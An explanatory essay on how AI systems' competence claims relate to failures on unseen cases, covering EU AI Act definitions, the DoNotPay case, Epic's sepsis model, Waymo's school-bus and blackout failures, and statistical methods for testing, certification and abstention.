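The European Union's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, gives claims of competence a legal definition. The text in force, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines *intended purpose* as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", who is roughly the organisation that develops the system or puts its name on it. This includes the context and conditions of use given in the instructions, technical documentation, sales material and public statements. The same article defines a system's *performance* as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so an advertisement can raise the standard a system has to meet under the Act.

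The Act also defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". For example, if a machine is labelled "adds numbers below 100" but its keypad accepts three digits, users can be expected to enter sums like 568 + 57, even though the label excludes them. The Act requires providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those used in recruitment or law enforcement, to consider the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use.

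The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in several respects but left these definitions unchanged. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in certain regulated products.

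### Systems with no list of uses

A chatbot built on a large language model will respond to almost anything a person types. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act describes a general-purpose AI system as one with "the capability to serve a variety of purposes", but doesn't list those purposes. If a company describes such a system only as a helpful assistant, it is hard to say which unseen cases that claim covers.

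Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes giving general AI systems an operational design domain (ODD) like those of automated vehicles. Khlaaf argues that without one, nobody can assess the risks because there are too many possible uses. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have never tried to approve vehicles in general. An ODD for an AI system would state its field of use (such as health, finance or law), the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could come, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as age and disability), and the assets at risk. A model used in several fields would need a separate risk assessment for each use.

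Under the proposal, a hospital that wanted to summarise patients' notes with a language model would have to specify that use and assess it, whatever the model could do elsewhere. But the proposal's categories are much coarser than the road types and weather conditions specified for a car. "Law" covers both filling in a parking appeal and predicting how a court will rule, and a model might do one well and the other badly. Khlaaf encourages users to add finer categories, but does not specify how to estimate the likelihood of each harm.

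Khlaaf also criticises developers who treat a system as safe because it does what they intended. A system can do everything claimed for it and still hurt someone if its intended use is harmful. That is a serious problem, but it isn't a failure of generalisation, because the system gives the answers its developers wanted.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose would include high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. An ODD has the opposite default, since any conditions it leaves out are outside the claim. The Commission's approach seems fairer to customers, who hear "assistant for any task" and have no list to consult. However, the guidelines are a draft, and even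 the final version will not bind the courts.

### Names that promise too much

A test's name can imply that a system has a broader ability than the test measured. If a model scores 95% on a benchmark called "reasoning", readers will tend to conclude that it can reason, but the score only shows that it succeeds on questions like those in the benchmark. Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. An intelligence test that depended mostly on vocabulary would have poor construct validity, even if its scores were consistent.

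In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 expert reviewers. They found recurring problems in how the benchmarks defined the ability being tested, chose tasks and scored answers. They concluded that these problems weakened the claims people based on the results.

This happened with Lample and Charton's network even though its subject is precise. Its test score was accurate and the test did consist of integrals, but "integration" covers far more than functions chosen because they have elementary integrals. Davis accepts a similar claim about chess, that programs analyse a board better than people, with only a very small qualification for boards that never occur. The two cases differ in how many reasonable inputs the test left out.

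Advertising can claim competence that the seller has never tested. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's output was as good as a human lawyer's. The final order, in early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming without evidence that the service performed like a real lawyer.

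Calling a service a "robot lawyer" implies that it can handle a very wide range of cases to a very high standard. Lawyers deal with problems that appear in no collection of examples, and part of their job is to recognise when a standard letter won't do. For the Commission's complaint, it was enough that the company had promised a level of competence without checking for it. The Commission did not have to show that a particular customer had received bad advice on an unusual case. A claim can be unjustified before any unseen case exposes it, and even if the service happens to work.

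### Changing the claim after a failure

Suppose a customer buys a machine labelled "adds any two numbers below 1,000", gets 5 for 568 + 57, and complains. The maker changes the label to "adds numbers below 100". The new label is true and will help the next customer, but it makes no difference to the first, who relied on the old one. Whether a claim covered a case should depend on what the maker was claiming when the person relied on it.

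Narrowing a claim is often the right response to a failure. But if a maker narrows the claim after every failure, while still advertising the system in the old terms, no failure can ever disprove the claim. A boundary is useful only if people can tell which side a case is on before they know whether the answer is right. A limit such as "numbers below 100" passes this test, because anyone can see that 568 is outside it. "Integrates functions whose integrals are elementary" is a true description of what Lample and Charton's network did well, but a student who needs the integral often can't tell whether the function is one of them.

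### Does a disclaimer remove responsibility?

There is a good case for letting makers limit what they claim. They can't foresee or test every use, and a customer who departs from the instructions often knows more about the circumstances than they do. If stated limits had no effect, companies would have less reason to be honest about them, and nobody could safely sell a tool for a narrow purpose. European law accepts much of this. Under the draft guidelines summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a system cannot count as high-risk under the list of sensitive uses if its intended purpose matches none of them.

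Responsibility can also pass to the customer. CEE Legal Matters gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft's terms forbid using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a company screens CVs with it anyway. That could change the system's intended purpose and make the company the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without its realising. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives a similar interpretation of the Act, under which an organisation can take on a provider's duties by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, even if it has developed nothing itself.

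However, a provider can easily add an exclusion to its terms of service, few people will read it, and the provider may profit from the uses it forbids. The European Commission says in the draft guidelines that "merely asserting" an exclusion is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and consistent across everything the provider publishes. If Microsoft's hypothetical ban on CV screening appeared only in its terms, and its advertisements showed a manager sorting applicants, CV screening would still be part of the intended purpose.

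From 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the AI Act will prohibit two further practices, which concern AI-generated sexual images of real people without their consent and child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that the ban will cover systems intended to produce such material. It will also cover systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it, if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. A provider therefore can't escape the ban just by saying that the system is for something else. Restrictions on use can count as safeguards, along with filters and training the model to refuse, but the safeguards as a whole have to work reasonably well.

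A disclaimer seems most defensible when users can easily tell which cases it excludes and the maker does nothing to encourage use in those cases. "Do not use above 100" on an adding machine meets that standard. "May make mistakes" under every chatbot answer does not, because users can't tell from it which cases to treat differently from the rest.

Even a good disclaimer reaches only the people who see it. The applicant whom Copilot wrongly rejects in the CV example never agreed to Microsoft's terms and may not know that the company used Copilot. Whether either company owes the applicant compensation is a separate question from which one has to meet the AI Act's requirements, and it depends mostly on other areas of law, such as employment and product liability.

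## What has happened when deployed systems met unseen cases?

Hospital patients and children getting off a school bus are in much the same position as the job applicant whom Copilot rejects. Outsiders have examined in some detail failures at Epic Systems, which makes hospital software, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Their findings make it fairly clear what each company claimed, whether the claim covered the case, what the system did and whether anything caught the error, but it is much harder to tell whether a learned rule caused the error.

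### A warning system for sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic released a model that uses a hospital's electronic records to calculate each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour, so that doctors can act sooner. The first version was a *logistic regression*, a simple learned model that gives each input a fixed weight and turns the weighted total into a risk. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters.

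Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a 2021 study in which Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the tool on patients at their own hospital and got an AUC of 0.63.

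The patients were ordinary adult inpatients, whom Epic had claimed the model would work for. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US health institute that supported the research, reports that 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays involved sepsis. The model sent alerts for 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Alerts for a random 18% of stays would have missed about 82%.

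Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital has to set its own. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of false alarms, but it would also have missed even more cases. It would not have changed the AUC of 0.63, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed, which is about 7% of the sepsis cases.

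Singh attributed the discrepancy to two choices in how Epic built the model, rather than to a mistake in its analysis. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the start of sepsis to when doctors intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it.

Here the intended rule doesn't fit the training set, which makes this a different problem from plus and quus. If a patient developed sepsis but the doctors missed it and the hospital never billed for it, Epic's data would record "no sepsis". A model that matched the data perfectly would be wrong about some of the patients for whom doctors most need a warning, and more data of the same kind would not help.

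Jenna Wiens, Tom Valley and colleagues, also at Michigan, later investigated what the model was relying on. They took the scores it had given 77,000 adults in hospital and calculated how often a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the figure was 87% when they counted scores from the whole stay, but 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53% for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

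Wiens suspects that the model was picking up the doctors' own suspicions. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already think a patient may have sepsis, and the first version used antibiotics as an input. Antibiotic orders resemble the ink marks on photographs of skin, which also reflected doctors' suspicions. An antibiotic order helps a model score well on complete hospital records, but it comes too late to help a doctor who has not yet thought of sepsis.

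The falling scores alone don't prove that the model used a shortcut. Patients have fewer symptoms and test results early in an illness, so they are harder for any model to sort. A comparison with Epic's second version, released in 2022, makes the shortcut more likely. For that version, Epic changed the type of model and let hospitals adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Version 1 had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. The table gives the results for version 2.

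| Health system | AUC | AUC before doctors suspected sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Patients with alerts who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2's performance fell by at most 0.03 when the researchers moved the cut-off back to the doctors' first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Version 1's performance fell further. The early records therefore contained useful information that version 1 had not used.

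Version 2 may still have the problem to some extent. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested it on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts. Its AUC did not fall when they excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores from after the first order for a lactate test, which doctors also use when they suspect sepsis.

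Dutta and colleagues also compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, and between 2,366 and 5,832 patients counted as having sepsis. A hospital that reads "AUC 0.94" on an information sheet therefore needs to know which definition the seller used.

Performance also varies between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for version 1 from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis and cancer were more common and where more patients had several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The thresholds in the table vary too. If each health system set its threshold to catch 60% of its cases,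 a score of 20 would set off an alert in Michigan but not at the other three.

Researchers found the problem with version 1 only by checking its scores against what happened to the patients, and their first results came out three years after the model's release. Doctors could still recognise sepsis without an alert, so the 1,709 missed cases did not necessarily go untreated. The study doesn't show how many people, if any, came to harm because a doctor trusted a low score. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, by Epic's count.

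### Driving past school buses

Waymo calls its driving system "Level 4", meaning that it does all the driving within set areas and conditions and nobody has to be ready to take over. School buses are an ordinary part of city driving, and every US state requires drivers to stop for one with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out.

In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. By 1 December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 similar incidents that school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

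Waymo explained the failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars stopped or began to stop for school buses, but then set off again too soon. Waymo had designed them to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, it released software that used a new method to predict what other road users intended to do. This software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off to clear the path.

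Each part seems sensible on its own, since drivers should let buses through and a car needs to predict what other vehicles will do. The error came from their combination, and Waymo said that it appeared only with the August release. Companies often train the part of a driverless car that predicts other vehicles' movements, but engineers could write "do not hold up a bus" by hand. Waymo's explanation doesn't specify which parts it trained, so a learned rule is a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

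On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus. The company later identified this as the first known case of the fault. Its engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they would no longer prioritise clearing the way over waiting for a school bus. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions.

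*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin district had documented 23 incidents by late January 2026, some of them after the update. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The August release can't have caused any of those nine that happened before 20 August.

One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's wrong answer. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account. It was published by the National Transportation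 Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

The car stopped, asked a person what to do and waited for the reply, which is almost everything one could want from a system facing a doubtful case. The fallback failed because the person was wrong. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, so the mistake was not unique to Waymo.

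Still, the question suggests that the software could not determine whether the bus's signals were on. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo had met the Austin district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". The system may have had trouble recognising the lights on some buses. That would be a failure to generalise in the ordinary sense, unlike the fault Waymo described in the recall.

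On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations had come after Waymo finished updating the cars, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

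On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across the city. Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for an answer.

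A backlog can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose the remote workers can handle 100 requests a minute. If 90 arrive each minute, hardly anyone waits. If 110 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after an hour a car that asks for help is behind 600 others and waits six minutes. Staffing that works on all other days of the year can therefore fail badly when demand rises by about a fifth.

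Waymo told a city hearing that about 70 people were on duty at any given time to help its fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles, or roughly 36 for each worker. The San Francisco power cut also disrupted the mobile network that the cars used to reach these workers. Most of the cars pulled over and parked, but there were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was preventing a fire engine from reaching a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo stopped taking passengers at about 6 p.m.

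The cars also got in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that workers may have to move certain cars first to clear such a jam, which is hard if they handle each car separately.

Waymo's claim covered dark traffic lights, and its cars apparently handled most of them well. They would probably also have passed a test that sent one car through one dark junction at a time. But Waymo had not prepared adequately for hundreds of cars meeting dark junctions in the same hour. The assumption of independence in Pai's No Entry calculation had a similar weakness.

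The available evidence doesn't point to a wrong learned rule. Lung and Carlson write that the lack of traffic lights "confused" the cars, but Waymo blames the queue. If a learned measure of confidence triggered the requests, learning contributed to the problem, but Waymo hasn't said what triggers them. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the company said it set up the confirmation procedure during its early deployment. That procedure may not suit a much larger fleet of 2,500 cars.

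Experts disagree about what to change. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to NHTSA, wants the government to regulate remote assistance and require a backup for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the cars depend on people too much. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators had required one. Riggs's view fits the power cut quite well, since the cars were held up waiting for people. It fits the Austin incident only if the car, left to itself, would have kept waiting. More staff would have shortened the queue in San Francisco but not corrected the wrong answer from Michigan.

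Waymo has since begun giving its cars more information about regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reports. Its cars were involved in further gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for driverless cars at major events and in emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

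### Limits that a company enforces itself

Waymo owns its cars, so it can keep them out of places where it decides they should not drive, whereas a customer can ignore the label on an adding machine.

In 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving after finding that its software might let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. The restriction applied while the company worked on a remedy, according to a recall notice from NHTSA. It was much broader than the fault seemed to require, since most stretches of freeway have no construction zone. But the software could not enforce a rule against entering closed zones, because it could not reliably detect when a car was in one. Waymo could enforce a limit on freeway driving because it could identify freeways from a map.

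In November 2026, after the restriction, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said the order followed "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101, so its cars must still have been using some freeways or have gone back to them.

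A system can detect a dangerous case and still respond wrongly. In May 2026, Waymo reported another fault, which affected 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads, a car might detect a flooded lane that may be impassable and slow down without stopping, and that driving into such water can cause a loss of control.

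Waymo could have used the same kind of limit around school buses. The Austin district asked it to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, which would have required only a clock and a map. Waymo refused, saying its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If that is true, a ban could have done harm, because human drivers would have made some of those trips instead. Waymo's public statements did not include the figures needed to check the claim.

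Limits on when a model is used also leave some patients without its help. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on version 2 during a patient's first hour unless standard blood count results are available. Following this advice, Wong and colleagues left out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, because the patients already met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. The limit keeps doctors from trusting an unreliable score, but those patients get no useful warning from the model.

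### What case reports leave out

Some failures are easier to find than others, so they are more likely to be reported. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives "Media Reports" as the reason for opening the investigation. Austin could count its incidents because its school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, and a city without such cameras might have just as many violations and report none.

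Most of these reports also lack a count of the cases that went well. Waymo says that its cars safely handle "thousands" of school bus encounters a week across the country. Two dozen violations over 20 weeks would be one in about 1,700 encounters if that means 2,000 a week, or one in about 8,300 if it means 10,000. Neither figure is a real error rate, since the violations come mainly from one city and the encounters from the whole country. Waymo also pointed out that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year, but human drivers meet far more school buses.

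The sepsis studies are stronger evidence because the researchers examined every eligible patient, including those for whom the model was right, so they could calculate how often it failed. They could also compare its scores before and after doctors acted, which is why there is better evidence of a faulty learned rule for Epic's model than for Waymo's cars. The public evidence about the cars isn't enough to tell fully whether a learned component, hand-written code, a sensor problem or a human mistake was responsible. The main explanation of the school bus fault also comes from Waymo, which has an interest in describing the fault as fixed.

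The cars that passed school buses in Austin were clearly in the wrong, though they hit nobody. And an injury doesn't prove that a system made an error. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school.

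A collection of failures can still show that a supposed condition for failure is unnecessary. The power cut shows that a system can fail without any disagreement among learned rules. Even if every rule that fitted Waymo's data had given the right answer at a dark junction, the cars that asked for confirmation would still have waited in the queue. These cases can't settle whether a failure has to fall within what the company claimed, because all of them did. They also can't show how often a system gets a covered case right when the fitting rules disagree, because nobody opens an investigation when the system gets it right.

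## Can such cases be found before they cause harm?

Researchers found the faults in Epic's model and Waymo's cars after hospitals and passengers had begun to rely on these systems. Engineers can look for such faults earlier by testing a system before release. They can also build it to decline cases it may get wrong, but this only helps if those cases can be identified.

### How many tests are enough?

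Suppose a system fails on a small group of inputs that will make up one in 10,000 of its queries. Each random test has a 99.99% chance of missing the group, so the chance that 10,000 independent tests all miss it is

0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

If the system has no other faults, it will pass all its tests more than a third of the time. About 1,000 out of ten million user queries would then fall into the group.

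Statisticians have a quick way to interpret a clean record, called the *rule of three*. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from finding the failure rate *p* that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 failures in ten million queries. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

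Finding and fixing faults also takes longer than one might expect. If a system has 100 separate groups of this kind, 10,000 tests will find about 63 on average. Even if engineers fix all 63 without causing new faults, the other 37 will produce about 37,000 failures in ten million queries.

These figures assume that the tests are drawn independently from the same mix of queries that users will send. If engineers use only numbers below 57 to test a machine that follows quus, they will always miss the fault, and the rule of three will give an upper bound only for the failure rate on those numbers. The figures also stop holding if the mix changes after release.

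Testers sometimes deliberately test a different mix of inputs from the one they expect in use. If they suspect a particular kind of input and make it one in 100 of their tests, 300 tests have a 95% chance of including it. Stress tests can therefore find faults much faster than random ones, but only if somebody first suspects the right kind of input. The share of stress tests that fail also isn't an estimate of the failure rate in use.

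### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose to turn this kind of testing into a legal certificate. They object that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks require high-risk systems to be acceptably safe without giving a number for acceptable risk or a way to check that a system meets it. Aviation does set numerical limits, such as no more than one failure per billion hours for a safety-critical function like flight control.

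Under the proposal, a public authority first sets a maximum failure probability, δ, and the range of input variation over which it applies, such as how much glare a camera must tolerate. The developer then has to show that the system stays within δ, using two existing tools that need only the network's outputs.

The first tool, RoMA, starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the network gives any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, RoMA can use the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. The second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many images in one category, such as "pedestrian detected", and averages the results. It then adds a margin for sampling error,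 calculated using Hoeffding's inequality.

Researchers have compared RoMA with an exact count on networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for the exact method. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This agreement is encouraging, but 1% is a weak check on a method meant to certify a failure rate of one in a billion.

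Levy and Perl use an automatic emergency braking system as their example. They divide the permitted risk between glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, and weight each by how often the car will encounter it. The example is a proof of concept, with no measured failure rate for a real braking system. They say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the necessary number of samples in advance. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the usual form of the inequality gives

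ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images,

which would take about 73,000 years at a million images a second. The reasoning behind the rule of three needs far fewer, about 4.6 billion tests without a failure, but that is still a great many. The approach therefore seems more practical for thresholds like one in 1,000 than for those used in aviation.

The paper describes other limits. The certificate covers only inputs within the agreed range and becomes invalid if conditions in use move beyond it. Random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic group of failures, so an unsafe system can be certified. The bell-curve assumption often fails for language models given text with typing errors, although the estimates in one such test were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth. Another limit is that gRoMA starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly, so it measures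 whether right answers survive small changes. It doesn't count a pedestrian whom the network misses even in perfect light.

The first stage would be useful even if the second used a different test. Once an authority had published a number, a developer's claim to meet it would be a statistical one that others could check and refute.

### Answering only where the rules agree

A doctor can't tell from a failure rate whether the system is right about a particular patient. A *reliable learner* addresses this by either giving an answer guaranteed to be correct or *abstaining*, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person or a fallback. Rivest and Sloan proposed learners of this kind in the 1980s, and El-Yaniv and Wiener later worked out how often the best possible one can answer. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) extended the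 theory to distribution shift.

In the earlier clinic example, the medicine failed at doses of 1, 2 and 3 and worked at 7 and 8, and the learner considers only threshold rules. To decide about a new dose, the learner adds it to the records twice, once marked "yes" and once marked "no", and checks each time whether any threshold rule still fits.

- At a dose of 12, no threshold rule fits "no", because the medicine already worked at 8. The learner answers "yes".
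- At a dose of 5, some threshold rule fits either answer. The learner declines.

The learner therefore answers only in the agreement region of its hypothesis class, where every answer is right if the class contains the intended rule. No learner can safely answer more often without further assumptions. At a dose of 5, the intended rule could give either "yes" or "no", so any guarantee that an answer is right would be false in one of the two cases.

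If the class is wrong, the guarantee can be wrong too. The learner would still guarantee "yes" at the poisonous dose of 25.

Real records also contain mistakes, so Balcan and colleagues require agreement among all the rules that get no more than a chosen share of the training set wrong. If the clinic allows for one wrong record out of five, the threshold could be anywhere from just above 2 to 8. The learner now declines at every dose between 2 and 8, including 3 and 7, which the clinic has already tried. This makes the guarantee more robust, but the learner answers less often.

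Distribution shift doesn't affect whether the answers are right, since the guarantee applies to each case separately. It does affect how many cases get an answer. Balcan and colleagues measure this by the share of new cases that fall in the agreement region, averaged over possible training sets. They bound this share using a *disagreement coefficient*. To calculate it, take all the rules that differ from the intended one on at most a share *r* of training cases, find the share of new cases on which those rules disagree, and divide by *r*. The coefficient, Θ, is the largest value this ratio takes for any *r* above a small number ε. With enough training examples, the learner answers at least

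1 − Θε − δ

of the new cases, where δ is a small allowance for an unlucky training set.

Suppose the training doses are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the medicine starts to work at 5. Rules that differ from the true one on at most a share *r* of these doses have thresholds within 10*r* of 5, so they can disagree only between 5 − 10*r* and 5 + 10*r*. That interval contains a share 2*r* of the training doses, so the coefficient is 2 if the new cases are like the old ones. At a second clinic, where doses are spread evenly from 4 to 6, the same interval contains a share of up to 10*r*, and the coefficient is 10. With ε and δ both at 1%, the learner answers at least 97% of cases at the first clinic but may answer only 89% at the second.

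These guarantees are hard to apply to large neural networks. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to implement their learner efficiently for such networks. Even an efficient reliable learner would nearly always decline to answer if it used the full class of networks flexible enough to fit either answer on almost any new case, because that class has almost no agreement region.

### Checking a new batch of cases

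A hospital that buys a model often has plenty of records from its own patients but doesn't yet know which of them will turn out to be ill. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, designed a check for this situation. The learner receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled new cases. It then either rejects the whole batch or accepts it and supplies a model. The check has to meet two requirements, each with high probability:

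1. If the learner accepts, the model's error rate on the new cases is below a chosen limit.
2. If the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

The second requirement excludes a learner that avoids mistakes by rejecting everything.

One of their methods uses the disagreement region. Suppose that the intended rule is a straight line through the centre of a map, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other, and that the training examples determine the line's direction to within one degree either way. The only points in dispute lie in two narrow wedges, which contain about 1.1% of the cases if the cases are spread evenly around the centre. The learner rejects a batch of new cases if too many fall in the wedges. Another method rejects the batch if the averages of the inputs, their squares and their products differ too much between the old and new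 cases.

The method assumes nothing about the new inputs, but the training inputs must follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. In the simplest version, one rule in the class must also label both the training inputs and the new inputs correctly. If no rule does, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on λ, the smallest sum of training error and error on new inputs that any single rule in the class can achieve.

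The size of λ can matter a great deal. If a second hospital defines sepsis differently, its records may look just like the first hospital's even though some of the correct labels differ. The check would accept the batch, and the model would misclassify those patients. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that nobody can generally estimate λ without labels for the new cases, which the hospital lacks.

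A check can also reject a batch that would have caused no trouble. For some classes of rule, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, devised checks that must accept a wide range of harmless shifts. They also separated training from checking, so a user with little computing power could check a model someone else had trained. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks, again with assumptions about the training inputs but none about the new ones.

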